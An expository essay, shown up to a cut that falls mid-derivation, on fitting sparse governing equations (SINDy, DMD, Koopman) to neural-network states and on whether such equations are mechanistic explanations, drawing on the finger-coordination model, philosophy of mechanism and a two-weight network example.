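# Whether a sparse governing equation counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network

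## How a sparse equation is fitted to a network

A governing equation gives the rate of change of a system's state as a function of that state. Physicists traditionally derived such equations from first principles. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which extracts them from recordings instead. The analyst supplies a list of candidate terms, and a regression keeps the few that suffice to reproduce the data, so the resulting equation is called "sparse".

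A neural network also has a state that changes step by step, and researchers can record that state in full. A few groups have therefore applied SINDy and related methods to networks, producing equations a line or two long for parts of systems with thousands to billions of parameters. Such an equation might describe the mechanism inside the network, or it might only summarize the trajectories the network produces. Which of these it does depends a good deal on choices the analyst makes during the fit.

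### What there is to record

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. They are set during training and normally stay fixed afterward. The activations are the intermediate results, which vary with the input. The arithmetic runs in layers, each computing new activations from those of the previous layer.

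Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. Each layer adds an update to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, while a small sub-network, the MLP, processes each token separately.

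Single activations often have no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as directions in activation space. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. One much-studied circuit in language models connects two attention heads (the units that make up attention). When a word recurs in a text, the pair finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it there.

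### Three kinds of time

A differential equation needs a time variable, and a network has several candidates. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, identifies three "clocks" in a language model: its layers, its training steps and the tokens it generates. Recurrent networks also step through sequences, so it makes sense to broaden the third clock from generated tokens to sequence time.

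Along depth, the layer number ℓ plays the part of time. For a residual stream x, the update is

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ), ℓ)

A residual layer has the same form as a step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. To advance dx/dt = f(x), Euler's method adds a small multiple of f(x) to the current x. A residual layer does the same with a step of size one. Farid also points out two weaknesses in the comparison. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the run lasts between 6 and about 100 steps, which is too short for most theorems about long-run behaviour.

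Sequence time suits recurrent networks best because they process one item at a time and update a hidden state with the same weights at each step, much like a standard dynamical system driven by an outside input. Text generation by a transformer fits less neatly because the state is the whole text so far. That state grows with every token, so it can never return to an earlier value.

Along training time the weights themselves move. Write θ for all the weights, L for the loss (the error that training reduces) and η for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent is then

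θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

which is Euler's method again, for a particle sliding down the surface L. Training on random batches of data adds noise, and engineers usually vary η on a schedule, so the rule drifts here as well.

On any of these axes, it matters whether an equation is closed, meaning that its variables are enough to determine their own future. An equation for a pendulum's angle alone is not closed, because the bob can pass through the bottom of the swing moving left or right, and its next position depends on which. Adding angular velocity makes the equation closed. An equation for a single token's residual stream alone is not closed, because attention mixes in the states of other tokens. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper on linear models of transformer depth, handles this by writing the recurrence for one token as a controlled system, meaning one with outside inputs. The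 alternative is to enlarge the state to cover every token, which requires a much larger regression.

### From recordings to a formula

The analyst first runs the network on many inputs and stacks the states into a matrix X, with one row per time step and one column per coordinate. The fitted equation can depend heavily on which states the data cover. Brunton and colleagues simulated fluid flow past a cylinder, a system of 292,500 variables, and described it with three coordinates x, y and z. When the data included trajectories that began away from the settled flow, they recovered quadratic terms, consistent with the known fluid equations. When they left those trajectories out, the same algorithm returned cubic terms in x and y, because z quickly settles to x² + y², after which the data cannot distinguish a term such as xz from x(x² + y²). An analyst who records only a network's typical runs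 risks the same mistake.

The next step is to project the data onto a few coordinates, because the number of candidate terms grows rapidly with the number of variables. Three coordinates have 56 polynomial terms up to degree five, whereas a residual stream of 768 numbers, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, has 296,065 terms even up to degree two. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it, does something similar with curved coordinates.

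Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* that neither tool generally takes the dynamics into account. A law that is short in one set of coordinates can be long in another. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) give the example of a filmed pendulum in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*. The motion is awkward to write down in the horizontal and vertical positions that the camera records, but it is a single sine term when written using the angle. Champion and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder and the sparse equation together, penalizing poor reconstruction, poor prediction of the derivatives and large coefficients. They tested this on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, after spreading it over 128 measured quantities. The fit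 returned an equation with seven terms that did not look like Lorenz's until they applied a further change of variables.

Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, push a recurrent network's hidden state towards a sparse equation during training, on the grounds that infinitely many hidden representations would serve equally well. The resulting network is built to follow a short equation. This differs from finding a short equation in a network trained for another purpose, where the projection may also create patterns of its own that need separate checks.

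After obtaining coordinates, the analyst estimates their derivatives, usually from differences between successive states. This is the delicate step for laboratory data. Li and colleagues show that differentiation turns a ripple of amplitude A and frequency ω into one of amplitude Aω, so fast noise swamps the signal. Network activations have almost no measurement error, but the steps between states can be coarse because there is no state halfway between, say, layer 5 and layer 6. The analyst can avoid derivatives by fitting a map from each state to the next.

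The library, written Θ(X), is the list of candidate functions: a constant, the coordinates, their squares and products, perhaps sines. Each function gets one column, which holds its value at every recorded state. The fit then looks for a matrix of coefficients Ξ, mostly zeros, such that

dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

Each column of Ξ contains the coefficients of the equation for one coordinate. *Ensemble-SINDy*, a paper on noisy and scarce data, recommends starting with low-order polynomials and extending the library until the models are both sparse and accurate, but notes that the library may not be able to express the true dynamics. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) states that SINDy's claim to find mechanisms depends on the assumption that the library can express those dynamics.

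That assumption may well fail for neural networks. *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (Mangan, Brunton and colleagues, 2016) modified the method for enzyme kinetics because ratios of polynomials are not generally sparse sums of a few library functions. Transformers also use division, in the softmax that sets attention weights and in the normalisation before each sub-layer. A short polynomial may still approximate the result well over the recorded range.

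### Deleting terms and refitting

Brunton and colleagues choose the terms with sequentially thresholded least squares, which fits all the terms by ordinary regression, deletes every coefficient smaller in magnitude than a cutoff λ, refits the remaining terms, and repeats until nothing changes. Testing every combination of terms is infeasible even for small systems. Mangan and colleagues count 126 candidate monomials for five variables up to degree four, which allow about 10³⁸ different equations.

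An example with invented numbers shows why the refitting matters. Suppose the true law is dx/dt = −2x, the library holds 1, x and x², and λ = 0.3. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the true derivatives are −2, −4, −6 and −8, but the estimates are −1.9, −4.1, −6.1 and −7.9.

| Stage | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regression | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| Delete below 0.3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | – |
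| Refit | 0.0 | −2.0 | – |
| Delete and refit | – | −2.0 | – |

The first regression passes through all four points exactly, and it is wrong. At x = 10 it predicts −14.5 where the truth is −20. The constant survives the first cut only because it was compensating for the square term, and it vanishes on the refit. (The errors in this example balance out, which is why the answer comes out at exactly −2.0.)

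The fitted equation depends heavily on the cutoff. All three terms stay at λ = 0.05, and none do at λ = 3. The equation also depends on units, since the algorithm compares raw coefficients with the cutoff. If the same x is measured in units a hundred times larger and called z, a cutoff of 0.3 now gives dz/dt = −2.06z + 1.94z², with a square term that the true law lacks. Li and colleagues recommend normalising the library's columns when their magnitudes differ widely. To pick λ, Brunton and colleagues plot accuracy on held-out data against the number of terms and look for the elbow, where further terms add little accuracy.

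Finally, the analyst simulates the equation from starting points not used in the fit and compares the result with the network's behavior. This is a harder test than matching derivatives one step at a time, because small errors accumulate over the simulation. In chaotic systems, even a nearly perfect equation drifts away from the individual trajectory. Brunton and colleagues recovered the Lorenz coefficients to within 0.03% and still judged the model by the overall shape of its motion.

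*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that most units of the residual stream correlate highly from one layer to the next. Predicting that the next state equals the present one (the identity baseline) can therefore score well, so a fitted equation should have to beat that baseline.

### The linear relatives

If the library contains only the coordinates, and the fit maps each state to the next, SINDy's regression reduces to an older method, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD). DMD finds the matrix A that best satisfies x(k+1) = Ax(k), then breaks A into modes, each with an eigenvalue. A mode fades if its eigenvalue has magnitude below one and persists if the magnitude is close to one. It oscillates if the eigenvalue lies off the positive real axis.

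Koopman theory explains why a linear fit can sometimes capture nonlinear behaviour. For example, the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + x(k)² is nonlinear because of the squared term. Adding u = x² as a third coordinate makes it linear, since u(k+1) = 0.25u(k) and y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + u(k). Koopman proved that tracking functions of the state always gives a linear system, but it usually takes infinitely many functions. Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi (2026), in *Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory*, note that a finite set is rarely enough to make the system exactly linear, so in practice the fitted matrix is an approximation. The matrix also tends to be dense, whereas SINDy aims for a few readable terms.

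### Fits to actual networks

Few studies apply SINDy directly to a network's internal states. Guerra and colleagues trained three kinds of network, two of them recurrent, to distinguish a real infection spreading over a contact graph from one in which the infected people were shuffled at random. They projected each person's hidden state with PCA, then fitted its value at the next step of the sequence using products, up to degree three, of the person's current state and their neighbours' states. They call the choice of library of candidate terms the "difficult and somewhat arbitrary part" of the method, and they matched theirs to the way these networks pass information between neighbours.

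Guerra and colleagues then added up the absolute coefficients for each contact and checked whether the contacts with large totals were the ones that had transmitted the infection. The recurrent networks scored between 0.66 and 0.92 across five datasets, and the convolutional network between 0.59 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the coefficients carry information about the input, but the score does not measure whether the equation can forecast the hidden state.

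Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, model how a toy network changes during training as it learns a series of tasks built from features the researchers defined. They feed in one feature at a time and record the vector that represents it in the network. The vector's length is the feature's strength R, and its overlap with all the other features is S. They then use SINDy to fit dR/dt as a function of R, S and the time since the feature first appeared, using a library of 286 polynomial terms up to degree ten. In the fitted relation, features lose strength fastest when they are weak and heavily overlapped, while overlap does little to weaken strong features. R and S can be interpreted in terms of the network's representations, which is seldom true of PCA coordinates. However, the relation is not closed, because it gives the change in R but not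 in S, so it cannot be run forward without measurements of S.

The closest examples that model change across layers are linear. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits one matrix to the layer-to-layer transitions for each topic of text and uses its dominant modes as a fingerprint. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) describes work by Jacobs and colleagues, who applied DMD to averaged states of a large image model and found eigenvalues inside the unit circle and near the positive real axis, which indicates modes that shrink smoothly from layer to layer.

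Such a fit produces a short formula or a small matrix that contains none of the network's weights, attention heads or circuits. If it predicts well on runs that weren't used to fit it, what does that show about the network?

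## What an equation must do to count as a mechanistic explanation

For decades, neuroscientists have written differential equations that describe what a brain or body does, using variables that correspond to no particular neuron or muscle. A short formula fitted to a neural network's states resembles these models. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such equations explain anything, and much of the dispute has concerned one equation for the movement of two fingers.

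### The finger equation

People who wag both index fingers in time with a metronome can keep up two patterns easily. In the in-phase pattern the fingers mirror each other, with matching muscles in the two hands working together. In the anti-phase pattern they alternate. If the metronome speeds up, people who began in anti-phase abruptly switch to in-phase. Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, modelled this switch using the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π for anti-phase:

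dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The coefficients a and b are positive and depend on the pace. Both sines vanish at 0 and at π, so a person who is exactly in either pattern stays there. What happens after a small disturbance ε depends on the coefficients. Near anti-phase, put φ = π + ε. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ about 2ε, which gives

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

The disturbance dies away if b/a is above 1/4 and grows if it is below 1/4. Near the in-phase pattern, the same calculation gives −(a + 4b)ε, so disturbances always die away. If a faster pace lowers b/a, the anti-phase pattern disappears when b/a reaches 1/4, and only the in-phase pattern remains. Slowing the metronome again does not bring anti-phase back, because the in-phase pattern is stable at every pace.

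The switch itself is weak evidence for the equation. *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips* lists it among the basic features that the modellers set out to reproduce. But the equation also has consequences they did not build in. The recovery time after a small push is proportional to 1/(4b − a), so with a = 1, recovery takes 15 times as long when b falls from 1 to 0.3. Random jitter in φ should also grow as b falls. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among pattern*, call these "non-trivial predictions", and experimenters have since observed both effects as the switch approaches. *Movement coordination* (2009), a reference article, describes the model as probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement.

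### Do the variables stand for parts?

Philosophers who call themselves mechanists would not count an equation as an explanation just because it predicts well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), "mechanism" in late twentieth-century philosophy of science came to mean a structure that accounts for what a whole does through the organization and activities of its components. Kaplan and Craver (2011) turn this into a test for equations in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. The variables must correspond to the mechanism's components or to their activities, properties or organization, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. A model that fails this test redescribes the phenomenon without explaining it.

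The finger equation appears to fail as a mechanistic explanation, because relative phase is a relation between two movements and neither a nor b stands for an identified nerve pathway. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) calls the broader class that mechanists reject "global models", in which a single principle connects inputs to outputs while the system stays a black box. An equation in the first three principal components of a residual stream would have much the same problem.

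It is less clear how much correspondence is enough. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes a separate paper in which Kaplan requires only that at least one variable correspond to at least one component, and that some of the causal dependencies correspond as well. The toy-network relation that Wasilewski and colleagues fitted arguably meets this very low standard, since one of its variables measures how strongly the network represents a feature, even though no term corresponds to a weight. Franklin-Hall finds the mechanist framework "plausible yet incomplete" and asks for further constraints. Kaplan and Craver answer that explanation comes in degrees, so that among models that pass the test, the one with more of the relevant mechanistic detail explains better. This makes the low standard less worrying, but it commits them to the view that leaving out relevant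 detail always makes an explanation worse.

### Prediction and intervention

Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, defend equations like the one for fingers as explanations in their own right. In their view, a model suffices as an explanation if it is accurate enough to describe what happens and to predict what would have happened in different circumstances. They illustrate this with an experiment in which Oullier and colleagues sat two people opposite each other and asked them to move their fingers up and down at a comfortable rate. The two moved out of phase while their eyes were closed, spontaneously synchronized when they opened them, and fell out of step again once they closed them. The model treats the two people as coupled whenever they can see each other, and it leaves out the retinas, nerves and muscles in between.

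Kaplan and Craver object that prediction is not explanation. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. This objection challenges one common reading of dynamical models. Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science*, argues that the finger model gives covering-law explanations, which derive an event from a general law plus the starting conditions. But a reliable law about barometers would also let us derive a storm from a falling barometer, without explaining the storm.

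Chemero and Silberstein's clause about different circumstances suggests a solution, but it doesn't specify whether the circumstances differ naturally or through intervention. If the weather had been different, the barometer would have read differently and the law would still have given the right forecast, but if someone had pushed the needle down by hand, the law would have failed. James Woodward's interventionist account, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), resolves the ambiguity by using interventions, such as pushing the needle, as the test. On this account, one variable helps to explain another if an intervention on the first would change the second, and the relation between them must hold over some range of interventions.

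*The Non-mechanistic Option* applies Woodward's test to the finger equation and concludes that the equation can explain without appeal to underlying mechanisms. The experiments do seem to be the kind Woodward requires. Experimenters can make the anti-phase pattern disappear by speeding up the metronome, and they can disturb a finger and time its recovery.

A mechanist can accept all of this and still want to know what connects the cause to the effect. A driver can know that turning a car's steering wheel reliably turns the car, over a wide range of angles, without knowing what connects the wheel to the road. The interventionist's best reply is that the connection is a further question, which requires intervening on the parts in between. That seems right, but it means that passing the test at one level doesn't answer the question at the next.

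Another difficulty, which matters more for neural networks, is that nobody can change φ directly. An experimenter can delay the left finger or hurry the right one, and the equation predicts the same recovery in both cases. That prediction may be wrong if the push also makes one finger swing less widely, because a and b depend on the size of the swing. The problem is larger for a coordinate computed from hundreds of activations. A researcher can raise it by one unit in countless ways, and an equation in that coordinate alone gives the same prediction for all of them. Interventionists can handle this by restricting the claim to the interventions for which the relation holds, but a researcher then has to find out which those are.

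### When leaving out detail is the point

Batterman and Rice argue that a "minimal model" can explain why many systems behave alike, by showing that the details in which they differ are irrelevant to the behaviour. Ross applies Batterman's version of this idea to a case from neuroscience in which one can see every step.

In 1948 Hodgkin identified a class of neurons, now called class I, that begin firing at a very low rate once the input current is large enough and then speed up smoothly as the current rises. Later researchers found such neurons in rats, in crustaceans and throughout the mammalian cortex. Their molecular machinery varies enormously. There are more than 100 distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel in its own mixture. Ermentrout and Kopell proved in 1986 that models of these neurons nevertheless reduce to a single equation,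 provided that they pass from rest to firing through the same kind of transition:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r represents the input. When r is negative, the equation has a resting state. When r is positive, θ keeps cycling, and each cycle is one spike. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns the equation into dx/dt = x² + r. A full cycle takes π/√r in the model's rescaled time, so the firing rate is √r/π. The rate rises smoothly from zero as r increases from zero, which is the class I pattern.

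Ross points out that this equation fails Kaplan and Craver's test, since r is an input and θ describes the behaviour of the whole neuron. Kaplan and Craver maintain that finding a similar pattern in other systems does not help explain the original case. Ross replies that neuroscientists wanted to explain the similarity itself. A full list of one neuron's channels would explain why that neuron behaves as it does, but not why neurons with different channels behave similarly. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related argument about computational models, opposing Kaplan's attempt to apply the same mapping requirement to them.

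Ross also argues that the equation explains why class I neurons are similar only together with the mathematical steps that reduce each detailed model to it. On its own, the equation might just describe or predict the neurons. Fitting the same curve to recordings from 50 neurons would therefore not explain their similarity.

The finger equation meets this condition in part. Relative phase φ repeats with every cycle, and swapping the two hands turns φ into −φ. If the hands are equivalent, the right-hand side of the equation must therefore be a sum of sin φ, sin 2φ, sin 3φ and so on. With a sin φ term alone, only one of the two patterns is stable, while with a sin 2φ term alone, both are stable at every pace or neither is. The observed switch needs both terms, and Haken and colleagues wrote down the simplest equation that has them. Many pairs of similar, weakly coupled oscillators should approximately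 obey it, whatever they are made of. This helps explain why the model also captures coordination in brain activity and between people, as *The situated HKB model* reports.

But if many mechanisms lead to the same equation, recovering it from data is poor evidence of which mechanism is present in any particular pair of hands.

### Joining the equation to parts

Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. In 2010 they proposed "dynamic mechanistic explanation", which still identifies the parts but uses equations to work out what they do together. Their main example was the circadian clock. *Explaining Features of Fine Grained Phenomena* recounts how Hardin, Hall and Rosbash found in 1990 that the messenger RNA and the protein of a gene called *per* both oscillate, about four hours apart, and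 proposed a feedback loop in which the protein shuts down its own gene.

It is easy to follow this loop in one's head and see how it could produce a rhythm. Whether the rhythm would last is harder to see. In the simplest version, with m for the amount of RNA and p for the amount of protein,

dm/dt = f(p) − jm
dp/dt = m − kp

where f falls as protein builds up, and j and k are rates of decay. These equations cannot sustain a rhythm for any choice of f. They shrink every patch of states at the rate j + k, whereas a repeating cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the same. Adding a delay or a third stage can keep the rhythm going, if the inhibition is steep enough. So a biologist with only the diagram might think the two-stage loop sufficient, and a biologist with only a fitted oscillation would not know that a gene was involved.

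Haken and colleagues did something similar for the fingers. They treated each finger as an oscillator and joined the two with a force that depends on the differences in their velocities and positions:

(v₁ − v₂)[−c + d(x₁ − x₂)²]

If both fingers swing with amplitude A, averaging the effect of this force over one cycle gives the phase equation again, with a = c − dA²/2 and b = dA²/8. The condition that b/a is below 1/4 then becomes A² < c/d. People swing their fingers less widely at a faster pace, so the amplitude eventually drops below this threshold and the anti-phase pattern is lost. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016) note in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action* that the reduction to a single equation relies on approximations, including the assumption that amplitudes change slowly.

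This improves on the phase equation alone because it connects the critical ratio to something an experimenter can measure separately. But it is still far from a description of the nervous system. Schöner and Nowak (2014) call the relative-phase dynamics a "direct phenomenological model", and the coupling force is nearly as phenomenological, since nobody derived it from nerves and muscles. Słowiński, Al-Ramadhani and Tsaneva-Atanasova (2020), in *Neurologically Motivated Coupling Functions in Models of Motor Coordination*, tried to bring the coupling closer to the nervous system by using cross-talk, time delays and feedback, and looked for settings that reproduce the falling amplitude and the loss of anti-phase. Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, found that the two-oscillator model has a significant amount of behaviour, in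 biologically relevant ranges, that experimenters have not yet observed. That behaviour may be real, or the oscillators may be wrong in some respect.

Looking for parts assumes that the system has parts with separate jobs. Chemero and Silberstein doubt that this holds for highly nonlinear systems, where one often cannot characterize a component without referring to the whole. Lamb and Chemero, in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, object that mechanists implicitly deny the importance of nonlinear interactions. Bechtel accepts that some systems will resist this approach, particularly those whose parts do not perform distinct operations. But he thinks researchers can search for parts and still discover a great deal of interaction among them. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, goes further, arguing that some dynamical explanations are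 already mechanistic, though the mechanisms they describe are far more complex and distributed than those philosophers usually consider.

Engineers explain computers in terms of transistors, which are strongly nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone can't rule out a mechanistic explanation. Bechtel's worry about distinct operations is more serious for neural networks, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated features.

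### Where researchers on neural networks draw the line

Mechanistic interpretability largely follows the mechanists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that humans can understand, and they trace its background to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism. They represent a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weighted connections as edges, so a circuit is a subgraph. In a vision network, for example, one feature may respond to curves and connect to later features that respond to more complex shapes.

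An equation in three principal components does not identify a node or an edge, and one cannot read the steps of an algorithm from it. A researcher in this field would probably regard it as a clue about where to look for a mechanism.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many of them informally assume that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine those variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can describe at some level. Causal abstraction, a recent proposal for a stricter standard, compares interventions on a hypothesized algorithm with interventions on the network.

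Simon and colleagues argue for a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics. Its mathematical laws would describe training, mostly through summary quantities such as the loss or the curvature of the loss surface, and would be judged by how closely they predict measurements. One of their examples is Cohen and colleagues' (2025) work on gradient descent, which tends to bounce from side to side where the loss surface curves sharply if its steps are large. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for several optimizers that use the full dataset at every step, a smooth flow with an added penalty on curvature closely models the whole course of training in realistic networks. The flow leaves out the individual bounces but keeps their average effect.

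Simon and colleagues want much more from learning mechanics than a good fit. They accept interim assumptions, but they think the theory should eventually follow from first principles and that researchers should state where it breaks down. This standard resembles Ross's condition on minimal models. It is more practical for neural networks than for neurons because researchers know a network's update rule exactly, so they can at least try to derive a summary equation from it. Simon and colleagues say this is difficult because networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

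They describe the two programmes as complementary, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. Interpretability remains largely qualitative, while laws about training explain little about what a network's features mean. Learning mechanics might explain why particular circuits form, or when it is safe to assume that features correspond to directions in activation space. Interpretability would supply phenomena for learning mechanics to explain. Chemero and Silberstein similarly argue that dynamical and mechanistic accounts of the brain answer different questions about the same system, and that neither is more fundamental. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle what any particular equation explains.

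### Four claims and the evidence for each

A researcher who presents a sparse equation for a network could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of recorded data | A few terms reproduce the recorded trajectories | The error and number of terms, compared with other equations of similar size, for a stated library and set of coordinates |
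| Prediction on new data | The equation forecasts runs that played no part in the fit | Simulations from new starting points that beat the identity baseline over a stated range of inputs |
| Effective equation | The equation, written in summary variables, also predicts the results of some interventions | Correct predictions that precede the interventions, and a check that different ways of reaching the same values lead to the same future |
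| Mechanistic explanation | The equation describes parts, what they do and how they fit together | Independent identification of the parts behind the variables and terms, and interventions on those parts that change the behaviour as predicted |

The choice of test data can make a forecast look better than it is. When someone wags their fingers steadily in phase, the relative phase stays near zero, so "no change" is an almost perfect forecast. Only data from near the switch, or from just after a disturbance, can show whether the finger equation does any better. An equation for a network likewise needs test runs in which the state changes enough for the identity baseline, which predicts no change, to fail.

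By these standards the finger equation is an effective equation. It predicts what happens when an experimenter changes the pace or disturbs a finger, and its variable summarizes two movements. Chemero and Silberstein would call that an explanation and Kaplan and Craver would not, but they could agree on what the experiments found. A derivation that shows why the omitted details do not matter, like Ermentrout and Kopell's, strengthens an effective equation considerably. Such a derivation can explain why different systems behave alike, but the summary variables still do not correspond to individual parts.

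A mechanistic claim can also cover only part of an equation. If a researcher traces two of an equation's seven terms to particular attention heads, the claim holds for those two, and the other five may only fit the data well. Conversely, a circuit analysis can explain how a network performs a task without producing a compact equation.

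## A two-weight network whose true equation is known

In most networks, nobody knows the true equation for a few summary variables, so it is hard to tell a correct fit from a lucky one. For a network with only two weights, a few lines of algebra give the exact equation, which one can compare with the equation SINDy would find from recordings. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network as its first example.

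### Deriving the equation

The network multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight a. Take the input to be 1, so the output is u = aw, and suppose the target is 2, with loss ½(u − 2)². Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Each weight moves against the slope of the loss:

da/dt = −(u − 2)w
dw/dt = −(u − 2)a

By the product rule, du/dt = w(da/dt) + a(dw/dt), so

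du/dt = −(u − 2)K, where K = a² + w²

The output approaches 2 at a speed proportional to K. This equation is not closed, because u does not determine K. A network with a = w = 1 and one with a = 2 and w = ½ both output 1, but K is 2 in the first and 4.25 in the second, so the second network's output rises more than twice as fast. Wang and colleagues call K the learning operator. In larger networks it becomes a matrix. Under ordinary gradient flow, this matrix is the neural tangent kernel, a standard measure of how a training step on one example changes the output on another.

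The next step is to see how K itself changes. Differentiating a² + w² gives 2a(da/dt) + 2w(dw/dt), which simplifies to

dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

Only u appears on the right, so u and K together are closed. Multiplied out, their equations are

du/dt = 2K − uK
dK/dt = 8u − 4u²

They are also sparse. A library of polynomials up to degree two in u and K has six functions, so the two equations have 12 possible coefficients, of which only four are non-zero.

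One more fact about this system turns out to matter a great deal. Since u² = a²w²,

K² − 4u² = (a² + w²)² − 4a²w² = (a² − w²)²

and the left-hand side never changes during training, because its derivative is −8uK(u − 2) + 8uK(u − 2) = 0. In fact the difference a² − w², with its sign, stays constant. Call it the imbalance D. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, trace this to a symmetry: multiplying a by some number and dividing w by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

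It follows that K = √(D² + 4u²). Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, use this to write a one-variable equation for any given start, which for a target of 2 is

du/dt = (2 − u)√(D² + 4u²)

So u does determine its own future once D is known, but D differs from run to run.

### A perfect fit to a misleading law

Suppose an analyst records only u, and every recorded run starts with a = w > 0. Then D = 0, the weights stay equal throughout training, and K = 2u. The equation for u becomes

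du/dt = 4u − 2u²

Given accurate derivatives, SINDy would return this two-term law with essentially no error. The law would also forecast new runs perfectly and easily beat the identity baseline, provided those runs also started with equal weights. Saxe and colleagues derived it for a general target s, as 2u(s − u), under the explicit assumption that the two weights are equal.

At u = 0.1 the law predicts a rate of 0.38. But a network with a = 2 and w = 0.05 also outputs 0.1, and there K = 4.0025, so the true rate is 1.9 × 4.0025, or about 7.60, which is 20 times the prediction. This network's output takes about 0.60 units of time to climb from 0.1 to 1.9, whereas the law gives 1.47.

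The law can even predict change in the wrong direction. With a = 0.5 and w = −0.5, the imbalance is still zero, but u is −0.25 and K is −2u, so the law predicts a rate of −1.125 when the true rate is +1.125.

Saxe and colleagues call equal weights a reasonable limit for small random starts, and a numerical example supports this. If a = 0.1 and w = 0.02 at the start, K is initially 2.6 times as large as 2u, so the two-term law is badly wrong, but by the time u reaches 0.1 the difference is about 0.1%. An analyst who recorded ordinary runs from small weights would see the law hold almost everywhere and could easily dismiss the discrepancy at the very beginning.

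Recording K as well as u does not help if all the runs are balanced, because K then equals 2u. This means 4u can replace 2K, and either 2u² or K²/2 can replace uK, which gives six two-term formulas for du/dt that fit those runs perfectly. For the network with a = 2 and w = 0.05, they predict rates from −7.6 to 8.0.

Delgado-Cano, Kracht and colleagues (2025), in *SINDy on slow manifolds*, describe the general problem. When all the data lie on a curve or surface that ties some variables to others, columns of the library become linearly dependent and the regression has no unique solution. They propose identifying the relation between the variables first, then fitting an equation only for the variables that drive the rest. On the balanced runs, this would give K = 2u and then the same misleading law. The method works for the systems they have in mind because trajectories that start off the surface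 quickly collapse onto it, where the reduced equation applies. In the two-weight network, however, gradient flow preserves D exactly, so an unbalanced run never becomes balanced.

Real training, however, takes finite steps, which reduce the imbalance. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that each step of size η multiplies D by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error u − 2. With η = 0.01, the run from a = 2 and w = 0.05 loses only about 0.4% of its imbalance over training. Steps large enough to make the output oscillate around the target remove much more, and Hofmann finds that persistent noise in the target can keep pushing the weights towards balance after the output has settled. The two-term law could therefore become more accurate during training because of finite steps and target noise, neither of which it includes.

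Recording runs with different imbalances makes the regression unique. A single unbalanced run is not enough, because K² then equals 4u² plus a constant, so the columns for 1, u² and K² are linearly dependent.

### What the correct equation leaves open

Even someone who has found the correct equations for u and K cannot work back to the weights. The numbers a² and w² have sum K and product u², so they are the two roots of

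s² − Ks + u² = 0

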